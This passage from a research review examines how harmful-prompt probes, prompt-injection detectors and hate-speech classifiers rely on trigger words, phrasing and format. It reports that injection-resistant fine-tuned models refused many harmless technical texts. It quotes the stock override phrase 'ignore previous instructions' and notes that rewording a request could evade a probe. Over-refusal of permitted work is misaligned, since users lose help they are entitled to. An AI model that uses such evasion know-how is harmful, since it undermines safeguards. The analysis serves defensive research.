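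Changing the layer or the kind of model didn't help much. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 23% to 46% of AdvBench whether they used the first, middle or last layer. Results were similar for base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants.

Later studies have had more success with unfamiliar prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that harmful intent corresponds to a stable direction in the activations of 12 models, and that this direction also detects it on three harm benchmarks left out of training. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on a mix of safety datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With HarmBench left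 out, the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.81. Wang and colleagues' probes for a Llama model of that size caught only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the training set.

The two measures are compatible, because a probe can rank prompts fairly well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. But the gap suggests that the collapse comes partly from training on a single harmful dataset, not just from using probes.

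### A word counter does nearly as well

Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to a language model. It counts how often each word appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts, and scores a new prompt $p$ by adding up the evidence from its words:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid p)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid p)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{w \in p}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

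On familiar data, versions of the formula that counted single words or pairs of words were between 84% and 100% accurate, with most results above 95%. A formula that counts words doesn't understand harm, so a high score on these datasets is no reason to think a probe does. But two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different information, so the researchers had to change the prompts to find out what the probes were using.

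### From bomb to bread

GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length the same. A probe that judges the act should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless. On the rewritten versions of AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the probes were right only 8% to 37% of the time, meaning they flagged 63% to 92% of prompts that were meant to be harmless.

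The paper is unclear about which answer counts as correct. One passage suggests that a probe that really detects harm would do much worse on the replaced prompts than on the originals, which would make 8% a good result. But the paper later describes higher accuracy on reworded versions as probes correctly identifying harmless text, which makes sense only if "harmless" is the right answer throughout.

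The false positives can't come mainly from words like "bomb", because GPT-4o had removed them. The replaced prompts still resemble the harmful training prompts in the wording around the removed word, so sentence form is a shortcut separate from topic. Swapping the support vector machine for logistic regression or a small neural network didn't eliminate this shortcut. Accuracy on the replaced prompts stayed between about 23% and 30%.

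But the researchers also told GPT-4o to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and their examples include "lauder clothes" in place of "launder money". Ordinary instruction datasets contain few phrases like that, so the probes may have flagged some harmless prompts because the English was strange. If GPT-4o left some prompts harmful, a few of the flags counted as false positives were correct.

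### What paraphrasing the harmless prompts did

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the replaced prompts, changing their wording and sentence structure but keeping their harmless meaning. Most of the false positives disappeared. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged when Alpaca was the harmless training set.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Flagged after replacement | Flagged after replacement and paraphrase |
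|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that wording strongly affects these probes' outputs, but not that paraphrasing makes them better at detecting harm. Testing that would require paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too. If the probes also passed those, paraphrasing would simply be moving any prompt, harmful or not, away from the wording they had learned to flag. This is quite likely, since the probes passed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets in the earlier results. An attacker could then get past a probe by rewording a request, so the probe would lack robustness to evasion as well as to shift. The paraphrasing instructions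 also asked for text that flowed naturally, so the rewrite may have removed the strange English along with the frame.

The language models seem to contain information about harm that the probes didn't extract. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They didn't ask about the replaced prompts, but a model this accurate seems very unlikely to classify a request about bread as harmful.

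### Alarming words and dangerous subjects

Vocabulary still affected the probes' judgments. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 harmless questions, many with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). These questions cover ten types, including figurative language, definitions, historical events and words with two meanings. The set also has 200 harmful contrasts, made with small edits such as changing "a Python process" to "a person". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless questions as harmful, but the paper doesn't break this range down by model or training set.

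Different probes, described in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), got almost all of these questions right. Schwarz trained them for five language models on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Each probe averaged the activations for each class and scored new prompts along the line from the harmless average to the harmful one. At a cut-off chosen to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. Schwarz used the highest value of each activation across all of a prompt's tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues used only the last token, and their methods also differed in other ways. A false positive rate on XSTest therefore applies only to the particular probe and cut-off tested.

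Schwarz's probes also failed in a way that didn't show up on XSTest. He assembled 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched by topic and similar in phrasing. In the main set of 70 pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The question about Python contains the alarming word "kill", but its subject is ordinary computing. A request to analyse malware during an authorised investigation is also harmless, but its subject is common in harmful data. A probe may not react to "kill" and still react to malware, so a low false positive rate on XSTest doesn't show that the probe has stopped relying on topic.

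The probes detected the act to some extent. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But scores often differed more between pairs than within them, so no single cut-off could separate all the harmful requests from all the harmless ones. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. Classifiers that counted words or strings of characters fell much further, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Schwarz's result is good evidence that probes do more than count words, though Wang and colleagues' comparison with Naive Bayes might suggest otherwise.

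David and Fomin address trigger words in another way, by appending the same short instruction to every prompt and applying the probe after it. The instruction asks the language model to sort the input into one of two classes. AUROC rose by up to about 4 points on unfamiliar datasets, and the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that trigger words don't explain the gain. They don't claim the same about sentence form, because the added instruction is itself a form. Their conclusion is convincing for the words in the instruction, but the probe may still depend on trigger words in the user's prompt.

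### If a developer masks only the topic

Suppose 400 of 500 harmful training prompts begin with "How to", but only 50 of 500 harmless ones do. To keep a classifier from judging by topic, a developer masks the subject words in every prompt. The rule "prompts that begin with 'How to' are harmful" still classifies 850 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, and the classifier can no longer use topic words instead. A classifier trained on this text could easily stop reacting to the word "virus" but start flagging recipe requests that begin with "How to".

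Whether this happens in practice is an open question, because Wang and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary text and altered only the test prompts. A probe trained on masked, replaced or paraphrased text might rely on form, as in the example, or on verbs and other words that describe the act.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a related test in which removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper presents this as a sign that the probes relied on surface vocabulary. But a probe that had only lost its information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so removing the words must have done more than hide them. It may have left the harmful prompts looking unusually innocent. Either way, deleting words doesn't give a clean measure of what the remaining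 words contribute.

### Changing the training data

One remedy is to add the replaced prompts to the training data with the label "harmless". As with any counterfactual twin, only the changed words ("bomb" and "bread") would then distinguish the harmful prompt from the harmless one, so a developer would also need to add harmless questions about bombs.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report this kind of experiment on a related task. Their probes are trained to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Classifiers for this task also have trouble with trigger words. The researchers matched each attack of one common format with two harmless training examples: the same point in the same task without the injection, and a notice in the attack's formatting.

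With the classifier held constant, the new data cut the median false positive rate on look-alike notices from 95% to 11%, and on injection-free conversations from 59% to 17%. Each set of added examples mostly reduced false positives on text of its own kind. Probes given only the injection-free examples still flagged 89% of the look-alikes, and probes given only the look-alikes still flagged 37% of the injection-free conversations.

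The remedy also worked less well on forms that weren't in the training examples. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probes flagged 49% of them, down from 92% but far above the 11% for the format they had trained on. In applications that the probes hadn't seen, false positives stayed low, but the probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default cut-off, down from 89%. A developer who wants to stop a probe from relying on sentence form may therefore need harmless examples in every form that attackers use, and should check each time for harmful prompts that the probe misses.

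The same approach has worked on probes meant to tell test prompts from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes misclassified as tests more than 94% of real-use prompts written in a benchmark's format. Training on pairs that separated format from context largely fixed this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's developers also train on such examples, including conversations that resemble a gradual cyberattack but never become malicious.

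Schwarz trained new probes for harmful prompts on some of his matched pairs and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose to at least 0.98, and the average of the false positive and false negative rates was between 4% and 11%. But word counters trained on the same pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.95, so the harmful and harmless requests must still have differed in vocabulary. This is the "my own car" problem from the first section, and it means the new probes may rely on different telltale words from the old ones.

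Tsatsos (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026) trained probes on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, both of which contain alarming words. On types of question left out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other people, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

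## Prompt-injection classifiers: false alarms set off by single words

A prompt injection is meant to make an AI system follow an attacker's hidden instructions instead of its user's. Developers often screen emails, web pages and other outside text with a small classifier, usually called a detector, that blocks anything it classifies as an injected instruction. Many known attacks contain some version of "ignore previous instructions", so "ignore" and "override" easily become trigger words. A detector may then flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

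### NotInject

To measure these false alarms, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of harmless prompts called NotInject. They ranked words by how often they occur in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and calculated for each word $w$

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where $R_b$ is the word's rank in the ordinary requests, $R_m$ is its rank in the attacks, and rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word ranked 40th in attacks and 4,000th in ordinary requests would score 3,960, which makes it a likely trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed candidates that had little to do with attacks. Using 113 of the remaining words, GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts. A third of them contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three. The researchers checked by hand that none was an actual injection.

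ProtectAI's second detector, then the best open one, flagged 43% of the 339 prompts in NotInject, all of which are harmless. Detectors from Deepset and Fmops flagged about 95%, and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99%. A detector that flags nothing would score 100%, which Li and Liu don't account for when they call ProtectAI's 57% accuracy close to random guessing. A NotInject score therefore needs to be read alongside the share of attacks the detector catches. Llama Guard 3, a general guard model, flagged one of the prompts but caught only 28% of attacks.

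Trigger words can't fully explain the worst scores either. Prompt Guard also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, and the Deepset and Fmops detectors flagged about 65%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), by a different Liu, left Deepset and Fmops out of a comparison because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in the test.

### Inserting and removing trigger words

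Li and colleagues, whose account of shortcuts appears in the first section, designed a more controlled test. They take a harmless prompt and make two more versions, one with an added trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" and one with an added random technical term of similar length and part of speech. The random term serves as a control because any out-of-place word might raise suspicion. A detector that reacts to the trigger word itself should flag that version far more often than the original, but flag the version with the random term only about as often as the original. According to the paper, a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, and the random terms had no such effect.

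The published figures come from a looser comparison between the 113 NotInject prompts with three trigger words and nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from other collections. The two groups differ in more than their trigger words, and the paper gives no figures for the random terms.

The detector with the rise of almost 50 points was LakeraGuard, a commercial product, which flagged 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with three trigger words. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's earlier result, where LakeraGuard flagged only 42 of the 339 NotInject prompts. Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, it would have flagged only 37% of that group. Lakera may have changed its product in between, or the two teams may have used different settings.

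Li and colleagues also deleted the trigger words from the same 113 prompts, which gives a closer match.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with three trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged without the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
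| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the trigger words removed more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's and almost none of Deepset's. The paper treats the table as evidence that trigger words cause refusals, which seems right for two of the five detectors. Trigger words may have a larger effect on the other three than the table shows, because deleting words leaves broken sentences that could also set off false alarms.

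### Models fine-tuned to resist injection

A detector is separate from the main model and can only block text or let it through. Developers can also fine-tune the main model (train it further) to ignore instructions in material it is only supposed to read, as StruQ and SecAlign do. Models trained this way also learn from examples of attacks, so they can pick up shortcuts too. But where a detector might block a harmless email, a fine-tuned model might read the email and then refuse the user's task.

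When Li and colleagues asked such models whether the NotInject prompts with three trigger words were injections, the increases in false alarms were smaller than for most detectors. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. Mistral wrongly flagged 3% before fine-tuning, 15% after StruQ and none after SecAlign. The test did not measure how often the models would refuse these prompts.

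*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured refusals on 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override". Models fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign refused 25% to 71% of them, while the original models refused none. Meta SecAlign, a newer model, refused 0.2%, but that figure must come from a different set of texts, because one refusal in 61 would be 1.6%.

Fine-tuned models can also learn where attacks usually appear in the text. SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that a model trained on them learned to ignore any instruction in the final sentence. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning reduced the problem.

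Position probably also explains a result that Li and colleagues attribute to topic. They report accuracy losses of up to 40% on subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. Llama 3's average accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and a mathematics competition fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. But the researchers didn't test familiar subjects for comparison. Three of the four averages for fine-tuned models also match, to within rounding, those from their experiment on position, in which every prompt contained two questions.

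In that experiment, accuracy fell mainly on the second question. With StruQ, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 68% to 60% when they came first and from 62% to 5% when they came second. It refused 90% of the second questions. The prompts for Llama 3 put the second question in a separate input field, where StruQ trains models not to follow instructions, so some of these refusals may be the defence working as designed. The losses are therefore weak evidence that the models had learned to distrust unfamiliar topics.

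### The InjecGuard remedy

To counter trigger words, Li and Liu added harmless text to the training data and left the existing examples unchanged. They first trained a detector on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged was a trigger. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of one to three of these tokens. After checking the sentences for accidental attacks, they added them to the training data and trained a new detector, InjecGuard, from scratch.

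| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 generated attacks added | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With the attacks and the 1,000 harmless sentences added | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The 435 attacks, which imitated formats such as emails, web pages and log files, helped the detector catch more attacks but raised false positives on NotInject by 11 percentage points. The harmless sentences more than reversed that rise without making the detector miss more attacks. Retraining from scratch mattered, because a detector that continued training on the new sentences still flagged 32% of NotInject. An older method of reducing shortcuts did almost as well as InjecGuard on NotInject (13.3% flagged) but caught only 65.5% of attacks. The paper's headline improvement of 30.8% over ProtectAI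 is relative. InjecGuard's average accuracy was 83.5%, about 20 percentage points above ProtectAI's 63.8%.

This is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen harmless text can weaken the effect of trigger words on a classifier. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject, using the same instructions, so part of InjecGuard's score may come from the similar style. The attacks in the test were also partly familiar. Liu examined the training data of PIGuard, a later release that gives the same scores as InjecGuard, and found 1,116 texts from BIPIA, one of the two sources of Li and Liu's test attacks. The overlap was with the half of BIPIA's attacks meant for training.

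### Harmless text from other sources

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tried a similar remedy on three detectors, each trained for a single application: an assistant that answers questions about Python, films or shares. Each harmless training example places a phrase containing a trigger word from NotInject between two harmless requests. On the researchers' own tests, the detectors flagged at most 2.05% of harmless prompts and missed at most 0.15% of attacks. On NotInject, however, CAPTURE reports 79% accuracy, so the new detector flagged 21% of the prompts, compared with InjecGuard's 12.7%.

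The way Kholkar and Ahuja built their data may explain the difference. They put trigger words into the harmless examples and had GPT-4o reword the attacks to avoid common trigger words, so in this part of the training data a trigger word could signal that a prompt is harmless. A detector that learned this reversed shortcut would do very well on tests built the same way. Kholkar and Ahuja also trained on 26 public datasets, which would have limited the effect, but a cleaner design would put the same trigger words in both the harmless and the harmful examples.

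CAPTURE also reports that InjecGuard misclassified 98% to 100% of both harmful and harmless prompts in five of six applications. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so a detector that is nearly always wrong separates the two classes almost perfectly but swaps their labels. Reversed labels in the test code seem a more likely explanation for errors this extreme than the unusual placement of trigger words, though that placement could push results in the same direction.

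Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested more directly whether this kind of training carries over to harmless text from elsewhere. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and the instructions given to AI systems, taking 872 from public collections and having the other 600 written to resemble attacks. On data like its training data, their best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and attacks caught. It still flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the specially written ones.

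Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data almost eliminated false positives on the specially written prompts, but many remained on the public ones. Adding more look-alikes of the same kind didn't eliminate this difference. Changing the cut-off wouldn't either, because in one training run about a third of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim didn't test whether look-alikes from public collections would work better. For comparison, they tried a fixed list of suspicious words and patterns, which flagged 23% of the harmless prompts and caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

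Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. Liu ran the AgentDojo tasks, which simulate office, banking and travel work, without attacks and passed the tool outputs to 15 detectors. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. In a related test, removing the field names from the outputs cut its false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks caught. Many of the false alarms in that test therefore came from the format of the text, which Li and Liu's check of single tokens wasn't designed to find.

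The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 did much better, flagging at most 0.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. With each detector's cut-off set to allow 1% false positives, they caught 61% and 69% of AgentDojo attacks, while PIGuard caught 2%.

Training on matched examples reduced false alarms from Kale and Vishwanath's probes even on one kind of harmless text that the examples did not include. This text consisted of instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The median share of these instructions that the probes flagged fell from 81% to 33% in applications that the probes had seen in training.

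### General guard models and LLaDA-Guard

General guard models look for harmful content such as violence or hate speech, and most of them rarely flag NotInject prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared several with their own model, LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each model flagged. Ranges cover different sizes of the same model.

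| Guard model | NotInject, one trigger word | NotInject, two | NotInject, three | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0–10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 19.8–31.9% |
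| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 26.7–72.1% |

These models may still have trigger words despite their low rates on NotInject. Li and Liu chose words that are common in injections, and a word like "ignore" has little to do with violence. PHTest, like XSTest, uses wording that resembles the harms these models are meant to detect, and several of the models flagged about a fifth or more of its prompts.

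Granite's increase from 2 to 12 false alarms per 113 prompts is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard's increase from 1 to 3 easily could be. The groups also contain different sentences, not the same sentences with more trigger words. ShieldGemma's low false-alarm rates come with poor performance on tests that include harmful text, where its largest version had an average F1 of 36 out of 100 at the standard cut-off, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard.

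Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard from LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. During training, they hid random tokens in the request or answer under review. The model estimated the missing tokens twice, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe". The difference gives the score for a text $x$:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

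When the text is an answer, both probabilities also depend on the user's request. A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Training uses 40,000 labelled examples. It penalises poor reconstruction under the right label and scores that point to the wrong one. When classifying, the model hides 15% of the tokens at a time and averages three attempts for each label.

LLaDA-Guard's masking differs from masking chosen words, such as the names of groups in hate speech, because the model has to predict the hidden words and still sees most of the topic. If "virus" is more common in unsafe training texts, it will tend to be easier to predict under the label "unsafe", which raises the score. The Naive Bayes classifier in the previous section adds up evidence from words similarly. But LLaDA-Guard also uses the surrounding words, so it can learn that "kill" is unremarkable next to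 "mosquito". In principle, its training could reduce the effect of trigger words without removing the association between topic and label.

One of the paper's tests suggests LLaDA-Guard depends less on the request than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do when it judges an answer. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe answers first with safe requests and then with unsafe ones. The share of answers flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It rose by less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging answers.

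The paper doesn't isolate the effect of training by reconstruction. In its closest comparison, the finished LLaDA-Guard predicts a label directly, without reconstructing the text. Reconstruction did better on all five benchmarks, but direct prediction was at a disadvantage because the model was trained to reconstruct text. The comparison also leaves out NotInject and PHTest. A fairer test would train a second copy of LLaDA to predict labels from the same 40,000 examples, then compare the two models' false positives at an equal rate of missed harm. Without such a test, it's unclear whether LLaDA-Guard's low false positive rates come from the reconstruction, the original LLaDA model or the choice of training examples.

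## Hate speech detectors: masking the words that name a group or subject

Li and Liu reduced false alarms by adding harmless sentences that contained the trigger words. Hate speech researchers have also tried hiding the trigger words, because detectors often learn to react to the names of the groups that hate speech attacks, such as religions or ethnic minorities. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) found that masking these names in the training text halved false positives on posts that name a group. However, overall accuracy fell a little, probably because the detectors missed more hate speech.

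### How group names and football came to predict abuse

An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, gave high scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the classifier's training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the data contained few harmless uses of it.

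To fix this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the words most over-represented in toxic comments. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. Then they tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences that differed in the group they named. The gaps between the false positive rates for different group names shrank by 29% in total. Adding the same number of random passages instead widened the gaps by 5%. The classifier's AUROC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96.

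Words that name a subject can cause the same problem. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so people who build datasets often search for subjects that attract abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular set of 16,165 tweets, many of them about whether women should be football commentators. In this set, "football", "commentator" and "announcer" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. A classifier trained on it flagged 70% of 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% of the 500 were abusive.

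When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 subject words from the dataset, the classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. That doesn't mean deletion made it worse at detecting abuse. The test tweets came from the same collection, where "football" really did predict abuse, so some of the original score was never going to carry over to other tweets. Deleting the subject words also left another shortcut in place. A single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising three people's writing style. (Researchers in authorship identification mask topic words precisely to isolate that style.)

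### Finding the words that predict hate

Ramponi and Tonelli tested masking both on the platform used for training and on other platforms, using posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a social network with a lot of hate speech) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). The people who collected these posts had avoided keyword searches, which should have limited the football problem. Between 5% and 11% of the posts in each set were hateful.

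To find predictive words, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $t$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,c) = \log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(t \mid c)}{p(t)}$$

"Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments and 0.5% of all comments, so the fraction is 0.03 / 0.005 = 6 and the PMI is about 2.6 with logarithms to base 2. A comment containing "gay" was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" must have been. "Feminist" appeared in 0.05% of toxic comments and 0.05% of all comments, which gives a PMI of zero.

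Ramponi and Tonelli calculated the PMI of every token on each of four platforms, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. Averaging lowered the rank of tokens that predict hate on only one platform, such as "RT", which marks a retweet. They kept the 200 highest-ranked tokens.

### Authentic and spurious cues

A slur and the ordinary name of a group can have the same high PMI, so two annotators labelled each of the 200 tokens by hand. Their labels fell into four categories.

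| | Names an identity | Does not name an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic cue | slurs | swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious cue | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids" |

An authentic cue should help detect hate on any platform, while a spurious cue is a shortcut. The annotators' agreement was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

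The list of 40 spurious identity words is mostly convincing, but the other spurious list, with about 80 entries, is less so. It includes "genocide", "murdered" and "illegal", which may well help indicate whether a post is hateful. It also includes many fragments of words, such as the plural ending "-s", which BERT's tokenizer splits off from words it doesn't know. Slurs are often among those words, so the ending may have a high PMI because of the slurs it follows, and masking the ending would leave the slur visible.

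### Masking compared with deletion

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on posts from one platform at a time and tested it on all four platforms. In some versions they deleted the spurious words from the training posts, and in others they replaced every spurious word with the same placeholder. They left all the words in the test posts.

The table shows averages over all platforms. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain a spurious identity word, and F1 is the average of the scores for hateful and harmless posts.

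| Change to the training posts | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity words masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Other spurious words masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Other spurious words deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
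| Only the most ambiguous third kept | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |

Masking identity words reduced false positives in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. The false positive rate of a detector trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront fell from 40.2% to 11.6%. Masking the other spurious words made little difference. The last row shows results for filtering, which kept only the training posts whose predicted label had fluctuated most during an earlier training run. Filtering had improved robustness to distribution shift in other language tasks, but here it lowered F1 and slightly raised false positives.

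Replacing a group's name with a placeholder may work better than deleting it. If a developer deletes "Muslims" from a hateful post, the post keeps its label, and the detector may learn to associate harmless words nearby with hate. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that the detector associates the placeholder with hate instead, which can't cause a false alarm because the placeholder never appears in a real post. The first section treated this effect as a flaw. It is partly useful here, but a detector that learns from the placeholder may also learn less from the insults around it.

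### Where the accuracy went

Ramponi and Tonelli describe their main result as a conflict between fairness, measured by false positives, and robustness to shift, measured by F1 on other platforms. The conflict is real but small. Masking identity words lowered F1 by an average of 1.9 points on other platforms and 1.3 points on the same platform, so most of the loss occurred even without a shift.

The loss on other platforms was also uneven. Half of it came from the three tests on Stormfront, where a detector trained on Reddit fell from 69.6 to 63.5. This may be because a post on a white supremacist forum that mentions Black people or Jews is quite likely to be hateful, so a detector that has learned to disregard those words loses a clue that is more useful there than on Reddit. By contrast, when a detector trained on Gab was tested on Reddit, F1 rose from 64.5 to 65.6 and false positives fell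 from 29.2% to 15.0%.

F1 normally rises when a detector makes fewer false positives. If it falls instead, the detector must be making more errors of another kind, most likely missed hate speech. The paper doesn't report false negatives, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate classification and how much from flagging fewer posts. Measuring fairness by false positives alone is also odd, because the people harmed when a detector blocks posts about Muslims are often also harmed when it misses an attack on Muslims.

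### Hating women and hating oranges

Masking the group can cause false negatives because the group, like the nerve agent in the first section, is part of what makes a text harmful. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) compare "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". The first is hate speech and the second isn't, although only the target differs, as in a counterfactual pair.

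Two numbers describe how a classifier uses a word. Necessity is the share of cases in which replacing the word changes the verdict from hateful to harmless. Sufficiency is the share in which the verdict stays hateful when other words are replaced and this one remains. The word "women" should have high necessity, because hate speech requires a target group, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

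Balkır and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency in six BERT classifiers. One, trained on tweets labelled for hate, had a sufficiency of 0.29 for women and 0.81 for Muslims. It flagged 2% of neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. Another was trained on the same tweets with broader labels for abuse, which doesn't need a target group. Its necessity scores were the lowest of the six for both groups (0.54 and 0.65). It flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as a dislike of cauliflower, while the classifier trained on the hate labels flagged 5%.

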